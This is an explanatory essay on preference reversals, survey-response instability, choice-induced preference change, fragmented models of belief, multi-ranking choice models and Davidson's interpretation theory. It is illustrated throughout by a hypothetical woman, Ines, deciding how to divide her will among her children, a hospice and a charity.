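Preference reversals usually come from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, rather than from a cycle like Ines's. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman showed this by adding a sum of cash to the choices. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. The experimenter then offers her $5 in place of either bet. If she prefers the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet, her choices form a cycle. If she prefers $5 to the $ bet, her price of $6 was higher than her own choices support. Only 10% of the reversals involved cycles,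 and the other 90% came from the mismatch. Ines's three answers were all choices, so we learn less from these experiments about her cycle than about what she might have said if the solicitor had asked her how much money each recipient should get.

Reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambles. In one problem that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose the road-safety programme that saved more lives, although it cost more per life saved than the other. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

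In another experiment, participants who chose between cleaner air and a better computer tended to choose the air, perhaps because it is easier to give noble reasons for it. When they put a price on each improvement, they tended to price the computer higher, and 41% of them reversed their preference. Participants considered the options together when choosing and one at a time when pricing, so either the change in task or the change in presentation could have caused the reversals.

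### How a question produces an answer

Answers to surveys, which offer no prizes, are at least as unstable. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times (the *retest agreement*), and about 30% would have done so by chance. Converse thought that many people whose answers changed had no real opinion and answered almost at random, while his critics thought these people had stable opinions that surveys measured badly. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) rejects both explanations.

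In their model, a person holds many *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and most people hold some on each side. A question brings one or a few of these to mind, partly by chance, though those the person has thought about recently are more likely to come up. The person then averages them to reach an answer.

Suppose the solicitor asks Ines whether she should leave anything to the charity, and she has six considerations in favour and four against. Three come to mind, and she follows the majority. If each is a separate random draw from all ten, so that she may think of the same one twice, the chance that she says yes is

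0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If he asks again months later, the chance that she gives the same answer, whether yes or no, is

0.648² + 0.352² = 0.420 + 0.124 = 0.544.

She therefore gives the same answer both times only about 54% of the time, barely more often than if she had tossed a coin for each answer. This happens even though she understands the question both times and none of her ten considerations has changed.

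She does have a stable tendency, since over many interviews she would say yes about 65% of the time. Test designers would treat that average as her true score. Zaller and Feldman accept that such averages exist, but deny that most people have a "true attitude" behind their answers.

Now suppose the solicitor mentions her children in his question, which makes each of the four considerations against the gift twice as likely to come to mind. The chance that any one draw favours the charity falls from 6/10 to 6/14, and the chance that she says yes falls from 65% to 39%. He has not given her a new reason or changed her mind about an old one. Her "true score" therefore depends on how he asks, and repeating the question would not show which wording measures her values.

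Real questions can have effects this large. In one Cold War survey, 37% of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73% would if interviewers had first asked them whether Russia should admit American reporters. Presumably the earlier question made them think about fairness. But framing doesn't always have such an effect. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, changed how questions framed four policy areas, and the pattern of support shifted in only two.

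Zaller and Feldman tested their model on a 1987 survey that asked some people, straight after each answer, what had gone through their minds. Interviewers asked them the same questions again a month later. Among people whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly split between the two sides of an issue, 50% to 59% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks all favoured one side, 87% to 96% gave the same answer. The evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 people each. People might also have made their remarks to justify answers they had already given, but remarks that other participants made before answering also predicted their answers, though less well.

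One participant, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. A modeller who had only the May interview would have described the teacher as a firm supporter of public spending.

One of the model's predictions failed. If people think of more considerations before answering, their answers should be more stable. With nine draws instead of three, Ines's retest agreement would rise from 54% to 61%. But when interviewers made people discuss a question before answering it, their answers were no more stable a month later, and the answers of less politically aware people were less stable. This may be partly because only the ordinary version of the questions explicitly offered people the option of saying they had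 no interest in the issue, so many of the least interested people dropped out of the group that was asked that version. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which people who tried to list their reasons thought too little about their feelings. A long interview with Ines might therefore produce a less typical answer than a short one.

Zaller later acknowledged that his theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. Even in its strongest form, the theory holds that people already have reasons before they are asked a question, but have not yet combined them into an overall judgment.

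Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, goes further in *The mind is flat*, arguing that people do not report the contents of an inner world when they explain themselves. On his account, they are "improvised characters of our own creation", and they will even justify choices they never made. In a talk also called *The Mind is Flat*, he argued that the illusion of hidden depths is useful, because without it people would behave more capriciously and inconsistently. Warwick Business School's *New book from Nick Chater argues there is no 'inner self'* summarises his view of personality as "like a tradition". On this view, if Ines has always put her family first, her past conduct is a precedent she may follow, and there may be no deeper value that explains it.

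In a review of Chater's book, Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) suggest that people may still gain valid insights into the mind by watching this constant invention, as long as they don't think they have uncovered a rich inner store. But Chater's evidence that people invent explanations doesn't rule out stable preferences. If someone makes up a reason for a choice, her explanation is unreliable, but a stable preference that she can't describe may still have produced the choice.

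### Values that change as people choose

If people construct values while choosing, their earlier choices might affect later ones. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues looked for such effects in an experiment with snacks, reported in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*. Thirty people stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between two snacks, knowing that they would receive one of their picks to eat. They picked the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time.

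Random error around fixed values could explain that figure. But 60 of the pairs came up twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. If their values had been fixed and their errors independent, the gap would have made no difference.

Zylberberg and colleagues then estimated how the values changed. Their method starts from the stated prices, adds a fixed amount to a snack's value each time a person picks it, and subtracts the same amount each time the person rejects it. The amount that best fitted the choices averaged 18 cents, so a snack that began at $1.50 would be valued at $1.86 after being picked twice. The method worked better when it went through the choices in order than when it went through them backwards. If the participants had simply misstated fixed values, which their choices then revealed, the order wouldn't have mattered.

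A second team's data gave the same result, but a third team's did not. In the third study, people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, which may have disturbed the pattern. Zylberberg and colleagues think the changes probably arise during deliberation. For example, seeing French fries may make someone notice a craving for salt, which then influences the next few choices. The researchers can't rule out that values change only after each choice. Appetite for food naturally varies, and they don't know whether the result extends to other kinds of choices.

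Psychologists have studied *choice-induced preference change* since the 1950s. In the classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this could happen without any change in preference. Someone who rates two items equally may still like one slightly more, and will then probably both choose it and rate it higher the second time. Many researchers now compare this group with a second one, who rate everything twice before choosing. If ratings change more in the first group, the effect Chen and Risen described cannot explain the difference.

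In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants. Choosing still changed preferences, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, and they found no evidence that selective publication explained the result. The effect is modest, but it makes someone's values harder to learn by asking. When the solicitor made Ines choose between K and H, he may have widened the gap between them.

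### Stable preferences and how much they settle

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice at Stanford, accepts that construction often matters but thinks his colleagues have exaggerated it. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he argues that much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. Most people don't know what a bet is worth in dollars, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Simonson thinks people also have *inherent preferences*, stable dispositions that they may not notice until they come across the right object. He thinks these preferences matter most when people experience the object.

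Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, add that some famous context effects presuppose stable preferences. Shoppers choose a product more often, for instance, when a shop also offers a decoy that is plainly worse than it. The decoy can sway only people who already prefer better features to worse ones. Kivetz and colleagues recommend models that combine both influences, such as one that Tversky and Simonson proposed:

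V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S).

Here v(x) is the lasting value of option x, g(x, S) is what the set of available options S adds to it, and θ is the weight of that context. Suppose Ines's lasting values are 1.0 for K, 0.5 for H and 0.4 for A, and context can add at most 0.3 to any of them. K then wins every comparison, because neither H nor A can exceed 0.8, but context can change which of those two ranks higher. A model could faithfully put K first and leave the other two unranked. But Ines also chose A over K, and with these values context would have had to favour A by more than 0.6. Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is hard at present to test whether a disposition or the context produced a particular choice.

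*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction and that his notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear. A man who has never ranked two restaurants may still choose the same one every week because he always picks the shorter queue and it is always at the same restaurant. His steady choices do not show that he has a stored ranking. The reply also argues that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as what they expect to enjoy, so experience is not a neutral test of their preferences. Experience also cannot test Ines's preferences about her will, because she will not be alive to experience the results.

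Both sides accept that some answers hardly vary with the situation and others vary a great deal. A modeller can measure that variation without deciding whether Ines retrieves her steady answers or constructs them the same way each time.

### A map in place of a ranking

If Ines constructs her preferences, the most accurate model of her is a map from situations to answers. An invented part of it might look like this:

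| Situation | Her likely answer |
|---|---|
| She chooses between K and A after talking about her grandchildren | K |
| She chooses between K and A after watching a report on a famine | A |
| She divides the money among all three recipients | Most to K, some to H and A |

The map contains no contradictions, because each answer belongs to a different situation. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the complete map her policy. They proved that a policy doesn't reveal a person's true values, but this isn't a problem for someone who thinks Ines had no settled values on the matter, since they don't need to look for any behind the map.

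The map could predict Ines well, and it might describe her mind if it also specified her considerations and how each situation brings them to mind. It would still be a poor guide for a surrogate acting in her name. The surrogate would have to decide whether to imagine her after the talk about her grandchildren or after the famine report, and the map gives no basis for choosing.

While Ines can still speak for herself, the solicitor can help her form a preference. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted designers of surveys about the value of nature to act as "architects" who help respondents build a defensible answer, for instance by having them consider each aspect of the decision separately before weighing them together. The philosopher Douglas MacLean warned that a doctor who explains the options while a patient is forming her preference helps to create it, and must do so consciously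 and without dominating her. The same applies to the solicitor, even if he asks only short, neutral questions, because those influence Ines's answers too.

Sugden, who criticises preference purification, would not ask the solicitor to find or build a ranking. He addresses his recommendations to citizens who might make agreements that benefit them all, rather than to an imagined benevolent ruler who decides what is good for them. His standard is opportunity, which *Taking psychology seriously* summarises as the view that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their decisions reveal well-ordered preferences. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he defends putting opportunity before welfare, and even before particular goods such as health.

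By this standard, the solicitor should keep all three options open to Ines, draw up whichever will she asks for, and let her change it later. He doesn't need to know which of her answers is the real one. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the proposal a step in the right direction, but argues that it takes too little from psychology. The proposal also depends on Ines being able to choose. If she loses that ability before she signs, keeping her options open no longer helps her, and whoever decides for her will need some other reason to pick one of the three.

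## The view that a person is several consistent parts

A person's answers may depend on the situation in a simple way. Ines, for example, might give one consistent set of answers whenever she thinks about her family and another whenever she thinks about strangers. She would then have had values before the solicitor asked, but more than one set. Several philosophers and psychologists think people's beliefs are organised this way. They call each consistent set a *fragment* and say it guides what a person does only in some situations.

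### A street, a railway and an atlas

David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used his own beliefs as an example. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. Lewis said he had held them in two overlapping fragments. One contained the belief about the street, the other the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

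This view explains how someone can hold a contradiction without inferring that the moon is made of cheese. That inference needs both "family comes first" and "family does not come first" as premises. Lewis thought that people reason from one fragment at a time, so they can't make the inference if the two statements belong to different fragments. Paraconsistent logicians block it by weakening the rules of inference, whereas Lewis was inclined to keep the classical rules inside each fragment and forbid only inferences that mix fragments. A person can therefore believe two things separately without believing them together, like the author in the "preface paradox" who believes each of her claims but doubts that all of them are true. Lewis believed that the street ran east–west and believed that the railway ran north–south, but none of his fragments contained both claims.

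The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), prefers Seth Yalcin's version, in which a person has an atlas and steers by different maps at different times. Egan argues against giving Lewis one map with a contradiction on it, because Lewis would not have behaved like someone who thought Princeton had an impossible geometry. He imagines asking Lewis which way is north. On Nassau Street Lewis points across the street, and on the train he points along the track. Each answer makes sense on a consistent map, but we could not use a single inconsistent map to predict which answer he would give in each place.

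Robert Stalnaker divided the mind for a different reason. He represented a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds they have not ruled out. In that model, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem, because the theorems are true in every world where the axioms are. Dividing the mind into fragments weakens this requirement, since someone who believes P in one fragment and "if P then Q" in another need not believe Q. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that the model still fails, even if we grant Stalnaker fragments and his further claim that mathematical knowledge is knowledge about language.

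Stalnaker also described a shrewd chess player who can't put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player wins his own game while sincerely giving terrible advice to people at the next board. Two fragments of his beliefs guide his behaviour at the same time, so a modeller has to specify which behaviour each fragment guides, as well as when.

### Access tables

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) point out that most readers know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but still find it hard to think of an English word that ends in "mt". They say this is because people can use the same information for one purpose but not for another. Similarly, an ordinary phone book contains everything needed to find out whose number 545-3899 is, but a reader would have to check every listing.

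Elga and Rayo represent this with an *access table*, which pairs each kind of situation with the information a person can use immediately in it. A small part of a reader's table might look like this:

| Situation | Information the reader can use at once |
|---|---|
| Someone asks how to spell "dreamt" | "Dreamt" ends in "mt" |
| Someone asks for a word that ends in "mt" | Nothing that helps |

When the reader solves the puzzle, the second row changes, although she has known the spelling all along.

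The tables can also describe people who contradict themselves. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but who helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. We could say that each witness believes the criminal had a beard and also believes he didn't, but the police couldn't tell from that description which witness will pick the bearded man out of a line-up. They could tell from a table with one row for line-ups and another for sketches.

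An access table is like the map from situations to answers, but its rows contain information instead of answers. Elga and Rayo combine this information with a person's desires to predict what she will do, so one row can cover many actions. For example, they can use the line-up row to predict whom the witness will pick from any line-up, including ones she has never seen.

### Separate stores in memory

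Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) that people keep beliefs in separate stores in the mind. They oppose the popular picture of a single "web of belief" in which any new fact can affect every other belief. Elga and Rayo, by contrast, don't claim that the rows of a table correspond to parts of the mind.

On their hypothesis, a person opens a new fragment when she enters a new place, and files what she learns there under that place. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert will recall it faster when something reminds her of Bar Bert. She can copy important information into other fragments, so she may have the same belief in several fragments, and new evidence may change only one copy. When she needs a fact, she first searches the fragment that her surroundings have already activated, then one whose heading matches what she is looking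 for. If that fails, she tries a fragment about something else she has noticed, and finally the largest one.

Contradictions survive because the mind automatically checks for consistency within a fragment but not between fragments. If something activates two conflicting fragments at once, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the fragments to merge and the person to then delete the weaker belief or move it elsewhere. They admit that this part of the theory is speculative.

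One of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's main pieces of evidence is a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the next one said there had been none. Afterwards, 90% of the readers who had seen the correction still referred to these materials, for instance by blaming "burning paint" for the toxic fumes. Yet over 90% of those who got the immediate correction remembered it when asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that questions about causes led readers to one fragment of their beliefs and questions about corrections led them to another. But the messages gave no other cause for the fire, so readers may have fallen back on the only explanation they had. The psychologists Sommer and Lombrozo also have evidence that people can hold contradictory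 beliefs without keeping them in separate fragments.

An experiment by Almut Hupbach and colleagues fits the theory more closely. People memorised twenty objects and later learned a second set. Some learned the second set in the original room, after a reminder of the first session. When they later tried to recall the first set, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. People who learned the second set in a new room, with a new experimenter and no reminder, mixed up the sets less, and about equally in both directions. If the reminder reopened the first fragment, the new objects would have gone into it, which would explain why the errors went one way. This is evidence that place and reminders affect how people store lists of objects. It doesn't show whether people store values in the same way, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect that the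 truth is somewhere between fragments and the web.

### Three rankings and a vote

Most of this literature is about beliefs, and Egan sets desires aside as "a different can of worms". But the idea applies easily to Ines's will. Suppose she thinks about it in three ways, each with a consistent ranking. When she thinks about family, she puts her children first and then the hospice, which nursed her late husband. When she thinks about need, she puts the hospice first, then the charity, and her children last because they are comfortable. When she thinks about years of life, she puts the charity first and the hospice last, because a hospice does not try to prolong life.

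Now let the three rankings vote on each pair:

| Pair | Family (K, H, A) | Need (H, A, K) | Years of life (A, K, H) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K or H | K | H | K | K |
| H or A | H | H | A | H |
| A or K | K | A | A | A |

The majority prefers K to H, H to A, and A to K. This is Ines's cycle, although none of the three rankings contains a cycle. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections.

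Whether the solicitor would see the cycle depends on how the rankings combine. If all three contribute to every answer and the majority wins, Ines will produce the cycle every time. If one ranking, drawn at random for each question, decides the answer, each of the three answers that make up the cycle has a probability of 2/3. She then produces that cycle with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%, and the opposite cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%. Under the logistic choice rule the two cycles were equally likely, so a modeller could use the difference in their frequencies to tell conflicting rankings from noise around a single one.

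A single ranking might instead determine all of Ines's answers in a conversation, which is closer to Lewis's picture. She would then never contradict herself within a conversation with the solicitor. But if each of the three rankings applied equally often and he pooled her answers from many conversations, he would find majorities for K over H, H over A, and A over K, a cycle she never expressed in any one conversation.

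### Choosing a partner

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, found cycles of this kind in a real experiment. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
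| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and money, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and money. Seventeen students chose in a matching circle, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Nobody produced the opposite cycle, and the other 45 students gave consistent answers. If the students had consistent values and followed the logistic rule, each of the seventeen cycles would have been as likely to go the other way. The chance of all seventeen going in the direction May's design favoured would be 1 in 2¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000.

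May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately. His data are also consistent with a less drastic conclusion, because each student made each choice only once. Some students may have ranked the partners in the order X, Y, Z but found X and Z especially hard to compare. A student who made a mistake only on that pair would produce the cycle May found, while the opposite cycle would require two mistakes.

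Later experiments disagree. *Transitive Mate Preferences* had participants choose repeatedly between potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. It compared four models with consistent preferences against four that allowed cycles, and overall the consistent models all fitted better. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries designed so that people's preferences might cycle. It found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on consistent preferences and chance.

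Their lotteries form a cycle in which each one will probably pay more than the next. For example, three lotteries could each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first; $1, $6 or $8 in the second; and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. All three pay $5 on average, but the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more has a preference cycle. That person follows one simple rule, so a cycle doesn't prove that someone has conflicting parts.

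### Combining the parts

If Ines does have three rankings, her surrogate might hope to find a fairer way than majority voting to combine them into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has a serious drawback. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that meets four conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings the parts have.
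- If every part ranks K above H, it ranks K above H.
- It compares K with H using only how the parts rank those two.
- It doesn't let the same part decide every time.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. He was writing about societies, but the proof applies equally to the parts of one person.

Majority voting fails the first condition, as Ines's cycle shows. The surrogate could instead give each recipient two points for a first place and one for a second, but this breaks the third condition and leaves K, H and A tied at three points each. Ranking only the pairs on which all the parts agree would leave all three recipients unranked. Ranking by family alone would ignore two-thirds of what Ines cares about.

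Arrow's rules use only the order in which each part ranks the options. A surrogate who also knew how much each part mattered to Ines could weight them differently. If family counted double, the children would get five points, the hospice four and the charity three, so the children would inherit. But the surrogate would need a basis for the weights, and the resulting ranking contradicts Ines's choice of the charity over her children. A model that keeps the three rankings separate can predict that choice, but it needs a further rule to settle the will, and her three answers aren't enough to determine that rule.

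### Enough parts will fit anything

A modeller who can add any number of parts can explain any behaviour. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study models in which each choice is the best available option according to one of several rankings. They prove that with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to fit a person's choices from every possible menu.

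Ines has three options, so two rankings will do. Suppose again that she picks K when the solicitor offers all three. At least two different pairs of rankings fit everything she has said:

| Menu | Her pick | First pair: K, H, A and A, H, K | Second pair: K, A, H and H, A, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| K or H | K | K, H, A | K, A, H |
| H or A | H | K, H, A | H, A, K |
| A or K | A | A, H, K | H, A, K |
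| All three | K | K, H, A | K, A, H |

Neither ranking in the first pair puts the hospice first, and neither ranking in the second puts the charity first. A surrogate trying to work out what the parts of Ines wanted would therefore reach a different answer with each model, and couldn't determine from Ines's choices which answer is right.

There are 24 possible patterns of choice from these four menus (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). A modeller who can pick the rankings freely can fit six of them with one ranking and all 24 with two, so the theory rules nothing out. It can be informative when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, almost all patterns need the full N − 1 rankings. If two rankings fitted someone's choices from every menu that can be made from twenty options, that would be a striking regularity.

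Even a small number of rankings can be the wrong explanation. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may simply like cake and not want to look greedy. Yet if there are eight slices, we need at least three rankings, and three are enough, to fit the guest's choices from every possible selection. Kalai and colleagues accept that when we know such a motive, we should put it in the model. They also admit that counting rankings is a crude way to judge an explanation, since its appeal also depends on how simply we can say when each ranking applies.

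Other models let a person's competing sub-agents, or "selves", act together, each with its own utility function. The model combines these functions to produce the person's choice, in a way that can depend on the menu of options. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* counts "mistakes" to measure how far a pattern of choice departs from rationality. Under one further assumption, it proves that a modeller generally needs at most five selves, or "reasons", for each mistake. Here too, a modeller can account for more inconsistency by adding selves.

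So the modeller needs evidence for the parts other than the choices those parts are supposed to explain. The solicitor could work out a family ranking from what Ines says after talking about her grandchildren, then use it to predict something new, such as whether she would sell her flat to pay a grandchild's university fees. If the prediction is correct, he has some reason to think the ranking is hers.

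### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes behaviour. To predict what Lewis will do, we need to know which fragment is active. But according to Norby, fragmentationists say only that the active fragment is the one guiding behaviour. Their law then amounts to saying that when people are disposed to act as if something is true, they are disposed to act as if it is true. If psychologists discover what brings each belief to mind, we can use their discoveries to predict behaviour and drop the fragments.

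He also doubts that fragments match any division psychologists have found. People seem to have one memory system for animals and another for tools. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not of facts about spiders, though both are stored in the system for animals. A fragmentationist would have to split that system into different fragments, and could make another split wherever two memories respond to different cues.

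His last objection is that acting on a claim in some circumstances isn't enough to count as believing it. Suppose a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, and for a few minutes you act as if it were. If that were enough for belief, you would believe the tooth is gold, which you plainly don't.

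Elga and Rayo answer this last point in *Fragmentation and information access*. They attribute a belief to a person only when her access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. Appearing in some row of the table is not sufficient, and a few minutes of polite conversation would hardly be enough behaviour. They also limit how finely a modeller may divide the rows. A good table covers as much of the person's behaviour as possible but has few enough rows to be systematic. The modeller still has some choice about how many fragments Lewis had, but Elga and Rayo can accept this if a table is a useful description and not a count of things in his head.

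Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the number of fragments as a fact about memory, not a choice for the modeller. They can also answer the charge of circularity, because they specify in advance what activates a fragment. Before seeing what a person does, an experimenter can know where she learned a fact and whether anything has just reminded her of that place. A drawback of this answer is that the theory could turn out to be false.

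*Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* argues that even this reply fails, since if beliefs are stored representations, the explanation lies in which of them a person can access, and dividing them into fragments adds nothing. This objection seems too quick against Bendaña and Mandelbaum. If people had variable access to a single store, the errors in the blue basket experiment could have gone in either direction, and separate stores explain why they didn't. Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, is more conciliatory. He argues that a model of belief needs both fragments and "mental files", which collect what a person knows about one individual or thing, and he tries to resolve a dilemma that threatens both ideas.

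### Who speaks for the whole

If the parts are real, it may be unclear whether they still make up one person. Egan mentions an extreme case in which one agent controls a body during the day and another controls it at night. He doesn't know exactly where ordinary fragmentation ends and several agents begin. Ines is nowhere near that boundary, since the parts of her that hold the three rankings share her memories and most of her beliefs.

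We might expect Ines to bring her rankings together before she signs. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022) argues that rational people must often follow trains of thought that make their minds more unified, though they needn't see every consequence of what they believe. It holds that a person should choose what to think of next as they should make any other choice, by maximising expected utility. That works well for Lewis, who wants to find the station whichever map he is using. Ines's three rankings conflict, so she would first need to know which one's utilities to maximise. Lewis could also check his maps with a compass, but there is no such instrument for deciding between a hospice and one's children.

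Egan doubts that a unified set of beliefs is always better than a fragmented one. A person who tends to form unreliable beliefs may do well to keep them in a fragment where they can't mislead her about everything else. It can also be sensible to use only the beliefs that suit the task. Someone driving around Baltimore needs what she knows about its streets but can ignore what she knows about New Brunswick.

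Values might divide by task in the same way. Perhaps Ines relies on her family ranking in private decisions and on years of life when she votes on foreign aid. A surrogate who knew this could reasonably follow the family ranking, because making a will is a private decision. But all three of Ines's answers were about her will, and if she had followed the family ranking, she would have chosen her children over the charity.

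## The view that only a mostly consistent mind can be interpreted

Philosophers who divide a person into fragments usually still make each fragment consistent. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought modellers have little choice about this. In the essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he argues that the content of a belief depends partly on how it fits with the person's other beliefs, desires and actions. On this view, a model full of contradictions would not be a model of anyone's beliefs. If he is right, some of the consistency in a model of Ines comes just from treating her as someone who has beliefs.

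### Making sense of a stranger

Davidson imagines an interpreter who has to work out from scratch what a stranger believes, what she wants and what her words mean. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The interpreter can observe only what she says and does, and any single action fits many combinations of belief and desire. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.
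2. He therefore has to attribute many beliefs and desires at once, choosing the combination that makes the best sense of her behaviour as a whole.
3. What a belief is about depends on its connections with other beliefs. We couldn't say that someone believes a piece of ice is melting if she had no idea that ice is cold, solid and made of water.
4. Many of these connections are rational ones. Someone who expects rain and wants to stay dry will tend to do something about it. If we attribute beliefs that break too many such connections, we lose our grounds for attributing those beliefs rather than others.
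5. So anyone who has beliefs must be mostly consistent, and must agree with the interpreter about most basic matters.

Philosophers call the interpreter's assumption the *principle of charity*, but Davidson considered it unavoidable rather than generous.

A formula that Davidson took from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey shows how an interpretation can break down. Write d(s) for how much Ines would like a statement s to be true, with zero for a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't". The probability she gives to s is then

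P(s) = 1 / (1 − d(s)/d(not s)).

Let s be "the hospice will win a grant", with d(s) = 3 and d(not s) = −1. The formula gives 1/(1 + 3), so she thinks the grant has a 25% chance. Now suppose she seems to want the hospice both to win the grant and not to win it, with d(s) = 3 and d(not s) = 1. The formula gives 1/(1 − 3), or −50%. A probability can't be negative, so the interpreter can't say how likely she thinks the grant is, and he will suspect that he has misunderstood her.

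Davidson also imagines someone whose preferences form a cycle. She prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, the medium house to a small one at $600, and the small house to the large one. When he calls this irrational, she replies that those are his standards, not hers. She says she would take the large house if all three were available, and that she prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is unavailable. Davidson decides that he should never have tried to make her accept the principles of decision theory. In his view, everyone who has preferences already accepts these principles, so a person who departs from them departs from her own standards.

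This conclusion is a weaker reason to make a model of Ines consistent than it may seem. Davidson requires her mind to be consistent overall, but he says there is no definite list of principles that she must never break. Her cycle concerns three bequests, and thousands of her other preferences may be consistent with one another.

### Causes that are not reasons

Like Lewis, Davidson thought that people can hold contradictory beliefs as long as they don't put them together. But nobody can believe "I am bald and not bald" while recognising it as a contradiction. An interpreter who attributes that belief to someone has made a mistake.

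Irrationality is hard to explain even when it is possible. We normally explain a belief by giving the person's reasons for it, but if the reasons are good, the belief isn't irrational. If we give only a physical cause, such as a blow to the head, we treat the belief as neither rational nor irrational. Davidson's solution is that a mental state can cause a belief without being a reason for it. Mental causes often work this way between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you come to look at it, my wish caused your visit but wasn't your reason for it. He argued that the same thing can happen within one person if their mind has partly independent parts.

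*Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston 2022) recounts Davidson's example of Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has good evidence that he will fail again. He believes that he will fail, but the thought is so painful that it causes him to also believe he won't. His pain explains the comforting belief but isn't evidence for it. Davidson divides the mind wherever one mental state affects another without being a reason for it. Unlike Lewis's fragments, the resulting parts act on one another.

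John Heil objects that Davidson's picture of the mind is implausible and that other models can explain irrationality. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, defends Davidson on both points. Johnston argues that interpreters can attribute inconsistent beliefs despite Davidson's worries, and that people often do better to use an inconsistent set of beliefs than to force it to be consistent. O'Brien, in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, invents a community called Gullible to argue that we could understand people whose thinking isn't logically consistent.

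Davidson's argument is most doubtful where it moves from what an interpreter can make sense of to what a person can believe. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are structures in the brain, rather like written sentences. If so, a brain might contain many contradictions that no interpreter could make sense of. Davidson thought of beliefs as a pattern in what a person is disposed to do, and nothing counts as a pattern if no interpreter could find it even in principle.

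### Beliefs as patterns that predict

Daniel Dennett shared Davidson's view of beliefs but emphasized prediction more. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We could trace the electricity through its circuits, work through its program, or ask what the best move would be for a player with its goals and information. Dennett calls the last method the *intentional stance*. We use it on a mouse when we predict that it will avoid the hole where it can see a cat and go to the one with the cheese.

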